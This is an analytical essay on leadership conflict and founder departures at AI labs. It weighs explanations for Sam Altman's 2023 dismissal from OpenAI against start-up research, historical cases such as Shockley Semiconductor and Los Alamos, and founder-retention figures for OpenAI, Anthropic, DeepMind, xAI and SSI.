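If safety concerns caused the dismissal, we would expect the directors to have objected beforehand to a particular decision about a model or to the speed of development.

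They did have at least one such grievance. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that a new model didn't need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Sutskever listed the episode in his memo under a heading about Altman lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior colleague. But Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. He complained that Altman had misled a colleague but didn't claim that the model was dangerous.

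Murati called her concerns "completely management related". McCauley came closer to citing safety as the reason. She testified that the directors doubted whether the nonprofit still had real oversight of the business, at a time when they expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

A text from the weekend after the dismissal supports this. Murati told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, and just didn't want his "hand on agi". She was reporting other people's views during a frantic night and may have exaggerated, but her account is unlikely to be a justification somebody thought up later. It suggests that the directors cared about Altman's honesty partly because of what they expected him to control. Directors of a furniture company might have tolerated the same behaviour, or at least taken longer to act.

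The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

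The summary is the clearest evidence against the safety explanation, but there are reasons to be careful with it. OpenAI paid for the review, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, so they had good reason to want the matter closed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI never published the report itself. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* calls the investigation mostly fake, drawing on a New Yorker article in which current and former employees said the lack of disclosure had shocked them. That judgment seems too strong, because WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's statement had described its reasons accurately, which was awkward for Altman and for the directors who had just declared full confidence in him.

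"Product safety" is also a narrow phrase. A director could be satisfied with every model OpenAI had released and still not trust Altman with a much more powerful one. WilmerHale's finding is stronger evidence against a dispute over a particular release than against that concern.

The four directors agreed about Altman but about little else, and they did not share a single view of how to make AI safe. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic, while none of the others opposed it and Toner seemed to him the most supportive. The merger would have been an obvious way to put OpenAI under more cautious leaders, if that had been the directors' purpose.

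### The power of the nonprofit board

OpenAI's structure affected both whether the directors could dismiss Altman and whether the dismissal would last. Its independent directors held no shares in the company, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no vote. If this arrangement caused the crisis, one would expect the dispute to have been about who had the right to oversee whom, and investors to have fought the dismissal.

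The directors complained that Altman resisted their oversight, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and his supporters. At an ordinary company, large investors would probably have heard about the plan to fire him and asked for better evidence or blocked it.

The board's smaller size also made it easier to dismiss Altman. Sutskever testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, and that this happened after several left in quick succession. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had all left in 2023 for reasons unrelated to OpenAI's hiring, which reduced the board from nine members to six. On a board of nine, the four directors who dismissed Altman would have been one vote short of a majority.

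However, OpenAI's structure can't explain why the directors distrusted Altman. A nonprofit board had overseen a company with investors since 2019, and it left him in place for four years. An ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive who kept it uninformed, but it would probably act more slowly and secure the senior staff's support first.

WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, gave important stakeholders no notice, and never gave Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Sutskever blamed the rush on inexperience in board matters. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. This was a misjudgement, because the value of their shares depended on the company's future. A more experienced board with the same powers might have kept Murati's support and told the staff enough to justify its decision.

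On a podcast in 2024, Altman acknowledged that the directors had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure of its own. His account is more believable because he benefited from the failure.

OpenAI's growth better explains why its chief executive was reinstated than why he was dismissed. By late 2023 the company had a valuable business, a powerful investor and hundreds of employees with money at stake. In 2017, when it was a charity with 55 staff and no shares, OpenAI would have had far less to lose by letting its chief executive go.

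| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth after ChatGPT | Murati complained of pressure for revenue; valuable shares gave staff a reason to want Altman back | The complaints began before ChatGPT; old and new staff signed the letter in similar proportions |
| Rivalry among senior people | Sutskever's memo covers a conflict over Pachocki; Altman had reportedly just promoted him | Sutskever had considered the dismissal for at least a year; he and Murati both signed for Altman's return |
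| Disagreement about safety | Dispute over the review of GPT-4 Turbo; directors reportedly didn't want Altman to control AGI | WilmerHale found no concern about product safety; Murati called her complaints managerial |
| Power of the nonprofit board | Directors could act without investors, who then helped to reverse the decision | The structure had existed since 2019; it doesn't explain the distrust |
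| Altman's conduct | Murati's complaints from 2022; similar accounts from Sutskever, Toner and McCauley; his admission that he avoided conflict | Much of the memo came from Murati; Altman denies deceiving anyone; WilmerHale found that his conduct didn't require removal |

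## Fast growth and leadership conflict in other organisations

Boards often dismiss founding chief executives, so Altman's firing was less unusual than his return. In *The Founder's Dilemmas*, a talk at Stanford, Wasserman (2012) reported that half the founders in his data had lost the top job a little over four years after starting their companies, and that the board had initiated 73% of these changes. People who follow only AI labs could mistake ordinary start-up problems for something specific to AI. The best check is to study large samples of companies that weren't selected because of their internal conflicts.

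### How often founders leave

How often founders stop being chief executive depends on the sample. In *The Founder's Dilemma*, Wasserman (2011) analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. By the time the companies were three years old, 50% of the founders were no longer chief executive, and fewer than 25% still held the job when their company went public.

He explained why in an interview for *The Hypergrowth Conundrum* (Voyles, 2013). Investors' money helps a founder finish the product sooner. The company then needs someone to run sales, finance and other departments the founder has probably never worked in. The investors also have seats on the board, so they can replace the founder if they think someone else is needed. By the third round of funding, 52% of founders had lost the job of running their company.

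Wasserman's earlier study of 202 Internet firms, *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success*, used event-history analysis and found that founders who were still CEO became more likely to lose the job when the company finished developing its product and when it raised money. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) confirmed the result for funding rounds across several industries. They also found that founders were more likely to keep the job if the top team had more specialised technical knowledge, as most AI labs' top teams presumably have.

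These studies support one version of the growth explanation, in which growth causes conflict between investors and the founder. But at OpenAI the investors sided with Altman. This version also doesn't involve newcomers or rivalry between prominent leaders.

A founder can try to avoid dismissal by keeping control, but this may reduce the company's value. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2016) studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that those whose founder still controlled the board or was chief executive were worth significantly less. He argues that founders must give up control to attract the money and people they need. A low value could also explain why founders keep control, because investors have little reason to seek control of a company that isn't worth much.

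The best figures on co-founders other than the chief executive come from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups. *Cofounder Breakup Rates May Be Slightly Declining* (Walker, 2026) covers 18,920 American start-ups that began with two founders and raised outside money. Of those founded in 2017, 25.6% had lost a co-founder by their fourth year. *Cofounder Departure Rates by Year After Founding* (Walker, 2025) counts individual founders rather than companies, in teams of two or three. Of the founders who started in early 2017, 17.1% had left after three years, compared with nearly one in four of those who started in late 2021.

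An older Carta post, *1 in 4 VC-Backed Startups Lose a Founder by Year 4* (Walker, 2024), reports that 24.1% of founders from 2017 had left by year four. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 figure that 25.6% of two-founder companies had lost at least one founder. For both to be true, both founders would have to have left almost every affected company. The older post probably gives the percentage of companies that lost a founder, mislabelled as the percentage of founders who left.

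Large founding teams lose people sooner even if everyone gets on equally well. If each founder has a chance p of leaving within three years, and they decide independently, the chance that a team of k founders loses at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 17.1%, the chance of losing at least one founder early is 31% for two founders, 73% for seven and 87% for eleven. A lab with many co-founders should therefore expect to lose one early, and the departure is weak evidence of how well the founders got on. However, in *Antecedents, moderators, and performance consequences of membership change in new venture teams*, Chandler, Honig and Wiklund (2005) studied separate samples of 408 emerging ventures and 124 new ones, and concluded that a larger initial team was an advantage.

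Carta's data can overstate conflict between founders, because many leave without a quarrel. The data can also understate it, because the 2024 figures exclude start-ups that had closed, and Walker points out that some disputes between founders cause the company to close.

Wasserman's most quoted statistic is weaker. He says "people problems", such as tension between founders or between founders and the people they hire, accounted for 65% of the reasons why promising start-ups failed. The figure comes from Gorman and Sahlman's *What do venture capitalists do?* (1989), which used a questionnaire sent to 100 venture capitalists in late 1984. Only 49 replied. They gave opinions on their own failed investments, and those who had backed a bad idea had a reason to blame the managers.

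Some founders fall out even without fast hiring or fame. Wasserman describes how Robin Chase and her co-founder agreed at the start to split the shares of the car-sharing company Zipcar equally. Chase then worked on it full-time for a year and a half while her co-founder kept another job, and she later called the deal the stupidest handshake she had ever made. The three former colleagues who founded Ockham Technologies agreed in advance how the shares would change if one of them worked part-time or never joined.

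Wasserman also found that teams of friends or relatives were the least stable, though they made up more than half of his sample. Teams of founders who had worked together before were more stable, perhaps because they were more used to discussing awkward subjects.

### Changing the founders' model

*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) is the study that best separates growth from a change of purpose. Baron, Hannan and Burton asked founders of young Silicon Valley technology companies how they had originally planned to keep, select and manage employees. They then asked the current chief executives the same questions and counted how many of the three answers had changed. They had usable data on staff turnover from 101 companies, covering 327 company-years between 1991 and 1995. The typical company had about 40 employees, and average turnover was 13% a year.

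Without other controls, their estimate was

√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660·d,

where turnover is in percent per year and d is the number of answers that had changed, from 0 to 3. This predicts turnover of 6.7% at a company that kept the founders' model and 20.9% at one that changed all three parts. Baron and colleagues give the difference as 3.92 percentage points, but they squared only the increase, 3 × 0.660, rather than the whole prediction. Their equation actually implies a difference of about 14 points.

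Changing the model had almost as large an effect on turnover when the study controlled for the company's age, size, funding and changes of chief executive. Growth did not affect turnover consistently. The study measured growth by including both current headcount and headcount at the end of the first year, and neither was significant in the main analysis (p = 0.39 and p = 0.18). Growth did raise turnover in some other versions of the analysis.

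Replacing the chief executive also seemed to raise turnover, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes in the model. A later study of the same companies, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), looked at survival, public offerings and company value. According to a summary by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007), changing the model did more damage than replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider.

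The employees who left seem to have been the long-serving ones. For each part of the organisational model that changed, the share of staff with at least five years' service was about 4.6 percentage points lower. That fits OpenAI quite well, since its longest-serving staff were the most attached to the idea of a research lab. A lab of 100 people that changed from a research charity into a software business would probably lose some of its early staff too.

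Growth may still contribute if it leads a company to change its model. A founder who expects to have thousands of employees can't keep choosing and supervising them as he did the first twenty. But the study suggests that employees can tolerate a lot of hiring if the company keeps the terms they joined under.

One model in the study, which Baron and colleagues called the star model, resembles an AI lab. The company hires elite people for their long-term potential and gives them interesting work and a lot of independence. The three companies in the comparison that kept this model had higher turnover than those that stayed bureaucratic. Turnover was also high at five companies that had replaced either the star model or a family-like "commitment" model with an inconsistent mixture. These samples are far too small to show that hiring stars causes trouble.

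One limit of the main result is that Baron and colleagues couldn't tell when companies changed models, so high turnover may sometimes have led to the change. They thought this unlikely, partly because nobody they interviewed mentioned changing the model to reduce turnover. Another limit is that they measured departures rather than conflict.

Growth may matter more for senior managers than for staff in general. Boeker and Wiltbank's *New Venture Evolution and Managerial Capabilities* (2005) followed companies founded between 1983 and 1995 for seven years each. The top team changed most at companies that grew either very slowly or very fast. If the pattern is real, it could hide the effect of growth in studies that look for a straight line. Suppose 30% of top managers leave in a year at companies with no growth, 10% at companies that grow by 50%, and 30% at companies that double. The best-fitting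 straight line through those points is flat, even though fast growth triples departures compared with moderate growth. (The warning about fitting curves to studies of star teams applies here as well, if the result depends on a squared term.)

Boeker and Wiltbank found fewer changes in top management where the managers came from different functions or owned more of the company, and more changes where venture capitalists owned more of it. So a fast-growing lab should lose more of its leaders than a moderately growing one, but who owns the lab and who sits on its board also matter.

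### Four histories

Statistical studies show how often leaders leave but little about why a particular group fell out. Four well-documented organisations are worth comparing because they differ enough in how fast they grew and in how many "stars" they had, meaning people who were already well known at the time.

| | Growth | Stars | Command | What they disputed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
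| Shockley Semiconductor, 1957 | about 30 staff after its first year | one | clear, but staff rejected it | his management and choice of product | eight scientists left together |
| PayPal, 2000 | very fast growth in users | few | unclear after a merger | the top job, software and brand | the board replaced Musk |
| Google, 2001 to 2004 | about 280 staff to 3,000 | few | shared by three people | little in public | no split among the three |
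| Los Alamos, 1943 to 1945 | 3,500 residents to 8,200 in two years | many | one director under an army general | research priorities and use of the bomb | almost everyone stayed |

William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping invent the transistor. That year he opened Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory in Mountain View, California, as part of Arnold Beckman's instrument company. He hired gifted young scientists, including Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who later founded Intel. Former employees remembered him as suspicious and overbearing. In the best-known story, after a secretary cut her hand, he suspected sabotage and wanted his staff to take lie-detector tests.

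They also disagreed about research. Shockley focused on a four-layer diode he had invented, while several of the scientists wanted to make silicon transistors. In 1957 they asked Beckman to replace Shockley. Beckman seemed willing at first but then backed him, and in September eight of the scientists left to found Fairchild Semiconductor.

This split was a revolt against a dominant leader, and neither growth nor the number of stars explains it. Everyone was new, as at any start-up, but there were few enough people for all of them to know each other, and Shockley was the only star. The case shows that clear authority doesn't prevent a split if the staff think their leader is unfit.

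**PayPal.** In March 2000, X.com, an online bank founded by Musk, merged with Confinity, whose founders included Peter Thiel and Max Levchin. Confinity had created PayPal, a service for sending money by e-mail. Both companies had been paying people to sign up, so the merged company was gaining users and losing money very quickly.

It also had two groups of founders, two sets of software and two brands. Its first chief executive, Bill Harris, left in May, and Musk took over. He wanted to promote the name X over PayPal and to rebuild the service on Microsoft's software, though Levchin's engineers preferred Unix. In September, while Musk was abroad, senior colleagues persuaded the board to replace him with Thiel.

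This fits the theory of status conflict well. The merger made it unclear who ranked above whom, only one person could be chief executive, and the fighting eased once the board had chosen. Growth made matters worse because every month of delay cost the company millions of dollars. But two slow-growing companies that merged would still have had to choose one leader and one brand.

**Google.** Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998. Their investors wanted an experienced chief executive, and the founders resisted for some time before accepting Eric Schmidt in 2001. Google had about 280 employees at the end of that year and about 3,000 three years later, according to its filings. Staff numbers grew nearly elevenfold, so at least 90% of employees at the end of 2004 had been there for less than three years. OpenAI took slightly longer to grow twelvefold from a similar size.

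Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt ran Google together, an arrangement that could have led to status conflict. In 2010, according to press reports, Schmidt wanted to keep Google's censored search engine in China, but Brin won the argument for ending the censorship. None of the three left over the disagreement. Page took over from Schmidt as chief executive in 2011, and Schmidt stayed as executive chairman.

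Google's leaders probably stayed together partly because Schmidt joined knowing he would have to share power with the founders, whose shares carried ten votes each. Page and Brin had also worked together since graduate school. But Google's advertising business was so profitable that the three men rarely had to choose between one another's projects. Google's history shows that very fast hiring doesn't have to split a company's leaders, but it can't show whether good relations or money kept these three together.

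The American government opened Los Alamos, its secret atomic bomb laboratory in New Mexico, in 1943. The director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, at first expected to need only a few dozen scientists. Including families, Los Alamos had about 3,500 residents at the end of that year and 8,200 at the end of 1945. Several Nobel laureates worked there or advised the project, including Enrico Fermi and Niels Bohr. Los Alamos did not split, which suggests that fast growth and many prominent scientists are not enough to split an organisation.

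The laboratory did have quarrels about rank. Edward Teller had hoped to lead the theoretical division, but Oppenheimer chose Hans Bethe. Bethe then wanted Teller to work on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. Teller preferred to work on a hydrogen bomb, which the laboratory didn't expect to build during the war. In 1944 Oppenheimer took Teller out of Bethe's division, let him pursue his own idea with a small group and met him regularly. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist from the British team, took over the work Teller had neglected.

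Seth Neddermeyer, who had championed implosion when most of his colleagues doubted it, got much less than Teller. When implosion became urgent, Oppenheimer put George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and explosives expert, in charge of the work. Neddermeyer resented losing control but stayed at the laboratory. Both he and Teller had lost an argument with their managers, much as Tworek did at OpenAI, but neither could start a company or join a rival.

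In 1945 the scientists also argued about using the bomb. The strongest organised opposition came from the project's laboratory in Chicago, where a committee under James Franck recommended showing the bomb to the world before using it on Japan. Leo Szilard, who worked at the same laboratory, sent Teller a petition to circulate at Los Alamos. Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who opposed the idea, and Teller didn't circulate it. Oppenheimer was on a panel of four scientists who told the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

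Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb.

The war made it easier to keep people together. They had a common enemy, the army restricted what they could say to outsiders, and resigning could look like deserting the war effort. Some of the disputes resumed later. Teller kept campaigning for the hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 the government opened the second weapons laboratory he had pressed for, at Livermore. Two years later he testified against Oppenheimer at a hearing that ended Oppenheimer's access to secret work.

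### What separated the calm cases from the quarrelsome ones

Neither the speed of growth nor the number of prominent people separates the organisations that split from those that held together. Google and Los Alamos both grew very fast and held together, while Shockley's laboratory split when it was tiny. Los Alamos also had by far the most prominent people.

In both calm organisations, the other senior people accepted the leadership. Oppenheimer had real authority, but he also found ways to keep people who lost an argument. Shockley's senior staff didn't accept his authority, and PayPal had no agreed leader until the board chose one. Explaining the calm this way is nearly circular if the only evidence that people accepted a leader is that they didn't rebel. The explanation is useful only with evidence from before a dispute, such as Schmidt's agreement to share power or the scientists' appeal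 to Beckman.

Money and the difficulty of leaving could explain the same results. Google could afford to fund many projects at once, and scientists at Los Alamos had nowhere else to work on the bomb. Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

These cases are also unrepresentative, because they come from conflicts that became well known. Shockley's laboratory is famous because eight people left and helped to create Silicon Valley. If they had complained but stayed, hardly anyone would now study how he managed them. PayPal's struggle is also well known partly because of what the people involved did later. Most of them weren't famous in 2000, so describing PayPal as a company full of stars relies on fame they gained afterwards.

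Uneven press coverage can make growth look dangerous even when it has no effect. If leadership splits occurred at 20% of 100 fast-growing companies and 20% of 900 slow-growing ones, there would be 20 splits in the first group and 180 in the second. If journalists covered 90% of the splits at fast-growing companies but only 5% of the others, the public would hear about 18 and 9. Two-thirds of the splits the public heard about would then come from fast-growing companies.

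The same bias affects AI labs. Reporters follow them so closely that a vice president's resignation can be international news, while a similar dispute at an accounting software company might never be reported. Existing data therefore can't show whether AI labs have more internal conflict than comparable companies, but the start-up studies show that other companies often lose founders and dismiss chief executives.

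### What is unusual about AI labs

Many employees of AI labs believe that their product could be catastrophic. Nobody at PayPal believed that about the company's choice of software, so losing that argument was easier to accept. Los Alamos is the closest parallel among the four organisations, but most of the argument there was about what the government would do with the bomb, whereas AI companies decide for themselves whether to release most of their models.

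People who leave AI labs can also find it unusually easy to raise money. Bankers for the eight scientists who left Shockley approached more than 30 companies before Fairchild Camera and Instrument agreed to put up about $1.4 million, perhaps $16 million in today's money. Murati raised more than 100 times that before her company had a product.

An AI researcher may have both a serious moral objection to a lab's work and investors ready to fund her if she leaves. Many scientists at Los Alamos worried about what they were making, but they had nowhere else to make it. Shockley's staff could leave, with some difficulty, but they objected only to his poor management and a diode project. Even if AI labs have no more internal arguments than Google did, a larger share of those arguments could end with someone founding a competitor.

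## Comparing AI labs by growth, number of founders and departures

People who left OpenAI started two of the five labs compared here. The Amodeis and their colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic, and Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). If fast growth or too many prominent people splits labs, the labs that grew fastest or started with the most founders should by now have lost the largest share of their founders. Founder retention, the share of co-founders still at the company, is a crude measure of internal conflict, but it is fairly easy to check because founders are few and newspapers report their departures.

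| Lab | Growth in staff | Founders | Still there | Two-year staff retention | Who controls the lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | about 12-fold, February 2023 to July 2026 | 11 | 2 or 3, August 2026 | 67% | a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | about 62-fold, start of 2023 to September 2026 | 7 | 7, late November 2026 | 80% | a trust elects most directors; the founders together cast 50.1% of other votes |
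| Google DeepMind | no separate count | 3 | 2, at last report | 78% | Alphabet |
| xAI | no reliable count | 12 | 1, since late March 2026 | no figure | Musk, through SpaceX |
| SSI | about fivefold, September 2024 to August 2026 | 3 | 2, August 2026 | no figure | private company; Sutskever is chief executive |

Several cells depend on who counts as a founder. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 named 11 people, including Musk. Altman and Brockman are still there, and Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits* quotes Brockman calling the two of them the "constant" through different eras of leaders. Wojciech Zaremba was there in 2025 and probably still is, since his departure would likely have made the news.

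xAI had 12 founders if Musk counts, as he does in The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026), and 11 if he doesn't. It is now a division of SpaceX and has continued to shed people. In November 2026 the division laid off about 60 who worked on its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

The DeepMind row counts the founders of the original British company: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman left in 2019. Including the founders of Google Brain, the research group Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, would change the count. SSI had about 10 employees in September 2024, according to Reuters, and over 50 by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. The SSI founder who left is Daniel Gross. Zuckerberg persuaded him to give up the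 chief executive's job and join Meta in 2025, according to Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv*.

The seven Anthropic founders counted here are the people who will control the founders' special share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that they don't include Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021 and whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder". He hasn't left, so retention is 100% with or without him. But who gets called a founder could distort a comparison between labs. Nearly a dozen other people left OpenAI with Dario Amodei, and only six of them are among the seven. A company that stopped calling people founders once they left would always have 100% founder retention. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a fairer test would follow everyone in the original group.

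### How many founders should leave anyway

Even without quarrels, a lab should lose more founders if it started with more of them or has been running for longer. Suppose each of k founders has the same chance p of leaving in any year, and they decide independently. After t years the expected number of departures is

k × (1 − (1 − p)^t),

and the chance that nobody has left is (1 − p)^(kt).

A p of 10% is a reasonable assumption. The Carta figures for start-ups with two or three founders imply about 6% a year for founders who started in 2017 and about 9% for those who started in late 2021. The next table leaves Musk out of xAI's row because he owned the company and could hardly have left it in the same sense as the other founders.

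| Lab | Founders | Years | Expected to remain at 5% a year | Expected to remain at 10% a year | Actually remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 11 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2 or 3 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 6 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 16 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 11 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 0 |
| SSI | 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2 |

The number of departures from OpenAI is close to what would be expected if each person had a 10% chance of leaving each year, so the number alone is not evidence of unusual conflict. However, Musk certainly left after a fight, and Sutskever left six months after voting to dismiss Altman.

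Brockman made a similar argument about executives in August 2026, telling CNBC that OpenAI is so much in the spotlight that every departure gets extra scrutiny. He had a reason to play down the exits, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, but turnover figures give his argument some support. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* names 11 senior people who had left that year by early October. SignalFire's figures imply that OpenAI loses 18% of its staff a year, and at that rate a group of 80 would lose 11 people in that time. A company of 4,500 could easily have 80 people whom a newspaper would call senior. Without knowing how many senior people OpenAI has, readers can't tell whether 11 departures is a lot.

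Media attention can't explain the departures at xAI. The company launched on 12 July 2023, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026), so the last of its 11 founders other than Musk left after about 2.7 years. If each had a 10% chance of leaving per year, xAI would have been expected to lose 2.7 of the 11 by then, but it lost all of them. The yearly chance would have to be 64% for there to be even a 50% chance of all 11 leaving in that time.

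By contrast, all seven of Anthropic's founders appear to still work there. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*, published after the company listed in November 2026, gives a current job for each. Seven founders over nearly six years make about 42 founder-years. If each founder had a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that all seven would still be there is 0.9^42, or about 1%. At 5% it is about 12%, and at the two rates from Carta it is about 7% and 2%. So Anthropic's founders have probably been less likely to leave than ordinary founders, though at the lower rates this could be luck.

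These calculations assume that founders decide independently, but friends who started a company together don't. If one leaves in disgust, others may follow, whereas a happy group will stay together. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance of leaving per year in the half of labs that are harmonious, and an 18% chance in the half that are quarrelsome. The average is still 10%, yet the chance that a lab keeps all seven founders for six years rises from 1% to 21%. For the same reason, losing every founder is much more likely than the simple formula implies. The Tech Portal attributes xAI's departures mainly to the restructuring that followed its merger with SpaceX, which would have affected all the remaining founders at once. The records of Anthropic and xAI therefore seem to reflect conditions at two labs, one harmonious and one disrupted, more than 18 independent decisions.

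SSI's single departure is unremarkable. If each founder has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the chance that at least one of three leaves within 2.4 years is slightly better than even. Still, SSI lost its chief executive after about a year, even though it had only three founders, at most a few dozen employees and no product. Rapid hiring can't have caused the departure, and Meta's offer is enough to explain it.

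### Staff retention

Founders are a small share of the staff at any large lab. Anthropic's seven founders made up about one in 12 employees at the start of 2023 and about one in 760 by September 2026, so their loyalty is weak evidence of other employees' loyalty.

The only public figures that compare staff retention across labs are SignalFire's 2025 estimates, which range from 80% at Anthropic to 64% at Meta. Press accounts differ on what was measured. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes the 80% as the rate for employees hired over the previous two years. Jackson (2025), in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*, describes it as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. The second definition is more plausible, because the first would include people hired only a month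 earlier, who had hardly had time to leave.

On that definition, Anthropic's group was small. The company had 85 people at the start of 2023, including its founders, so SignalFire was probably following 80 to 100 employees. Two or three more resignations would have put Anthropic behind DeepMind. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is more likely to be real, but the employees SignalFire followed at Anthropic make up less than 2% of its current staff. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the thousands who have joined since.

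Noncompete clauses and retention bonuses also affect how many people leave. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind was enforcing noncompete clauses of six to twelve months on some researchers, who stayed on full pay but couldn't work for a rival. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million, plus extra shares worth $20 million or more, to stop people from joining SSI. A lab can therefore keep unhappy people by delaying their move to a rival or paying them more to stay.

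SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely in DeepMind's case. If these ratios compare the numbers of people who moved, they partly reflect company size. OpenAI had about 2.6 times as many employees as Anthropic in late 2023, so if engineers at both companies had been equally keen to switch, about 2.6 would have moved to Anthropic for every one who went the other way. That leaves a ratio of roughly three to one that size doesn't explain. If the ratios are already adjusted for size, the preference for Anthropic was stronger than that. SignalFire's researchers said they expected some of the movement because Anthropic was the "hot new startup", but they found the scale striking.

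### Why Anthropic's founders may have stayed

Anthropic is the main counterexample to the claim that growth splits labs. It grew from 85 people to about 5,300 in under four years and kept every founder. It also hired prominent outsiders, including Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger and executives from Stripe and Netflix, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

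Anthropic's record of growing fast without losing a founder is stronger evidence against a bold claim about growth than against a modest one. Suppose one person thinks a lab growing this fast has a 90% chance of losing a founder, while a sceptic thinks the chance is 50%. If both views seemed equally likely beforehand, Anthropic's record lowers the probability that the first is right to about 17%. But if the claim is only that fast growth raises the risk from 40% to 60%, the same record lowers the probability that the claim is right only from 50% to 40%.

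One explanation for the low level of conflict is that the founders had already taken the same side in an earlier dispute. They had worked together at OpenAI, disagreed with the same leaders and left at about the same time, so anyone who would have taken the other side was still at OpenAI. This is consistent with Wasserman's finding that former colleagues make more stable founding teams. However, he also found that teams of relatives or friends are the least stable, and two of the seven founders are brother and sister.

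Founders who come from OpenAI don't always stay together. Many of Thinking Machines Lab's founders came from OpenAI, as Anthropic's did, but the lab lost at least three co-founders within a year. Anthropic's founders may have stayed together because they left OpenAI over a shared complaint, whereas Mira Murati's colleagues at Thinking Machines had left at various times and for various reasons.

Shared control is the explanation most visible in Anthropic's legal documents. The founders' company, Founder LLC, will hold the single Class F share. Financial Express reports that each founder still at Anthropic gets one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can outvote Dario Amodei, and he and his sister need two other founders to win a vote. It also reports that the founders have nearly equal stakes, each owning between 3.6% and 3.7% of the ordinary shares before the offering. In 2017,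 by contrast, OpenAI's founders argued over whether Musk should have more than half of the shares.

The arrangement gives the founders less to fight about, because none of them can win control of the company by pushing out one rival. But it can't explain why they stayed from 2021 to 2026, since Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share just before the offering closed. Staying together probably helped make the arrangement possible, because founders who had fallen out would have had trouble agreeing on who should be in the group. These seven had worked together for more than five years and could agree to share power. If the nearly equal shareholdings date from the company's first years, they are better evidence that equality helped keep the founders together.

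Outsiders also have little power to remove Anthropic's founders. Boards initiated most founder dismissals in Wasserman's data, usually after investors had gained seats. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, although the trust elects most of the directors and could presumably install a board that replaced Dario. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has also used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee. The founders may have stayed partly because their legal position is strong, rather than because they have good relations with everyone else.

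They also have different jobs. According to The Week, Brown is in charge of computing, Kaplan of science, McCandlish of technical design, Olah of interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and Clark of public policy research. If people fight over rank mainly when they want the same job, this division should reduce conflict.

McCandlish is the most interesting of them for the theory of status conflict. He was in charge of technology until October 2025, when Anthropic made Rahul Patil, a prominent outsider from Stripe, chief technology officer. McCandlish became chief architect, and both men reported to Daniela Amodei. At another lab, a founder replaced in this way might have resigned, but McCandlish was still at Anthropic a year later, and there is no public sign of a quarrel. He may have been glad to hand over the management of a fast-growing engineering department.

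Anthropic's leaders put more weight on the mission. When Meta was making enormous offers in 2025, Dario Amodei said that Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", meaning agreement with the company's purpose. Jackson reports Amodei's claim that several employees wouldn't speak to Zuckerberg, but adds that at least two engineers had reportedly gone to Meta. Amodei refused to match the offers partly because he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. That policy may have prevented resentment over pay whether or not the staff cared about the mission.

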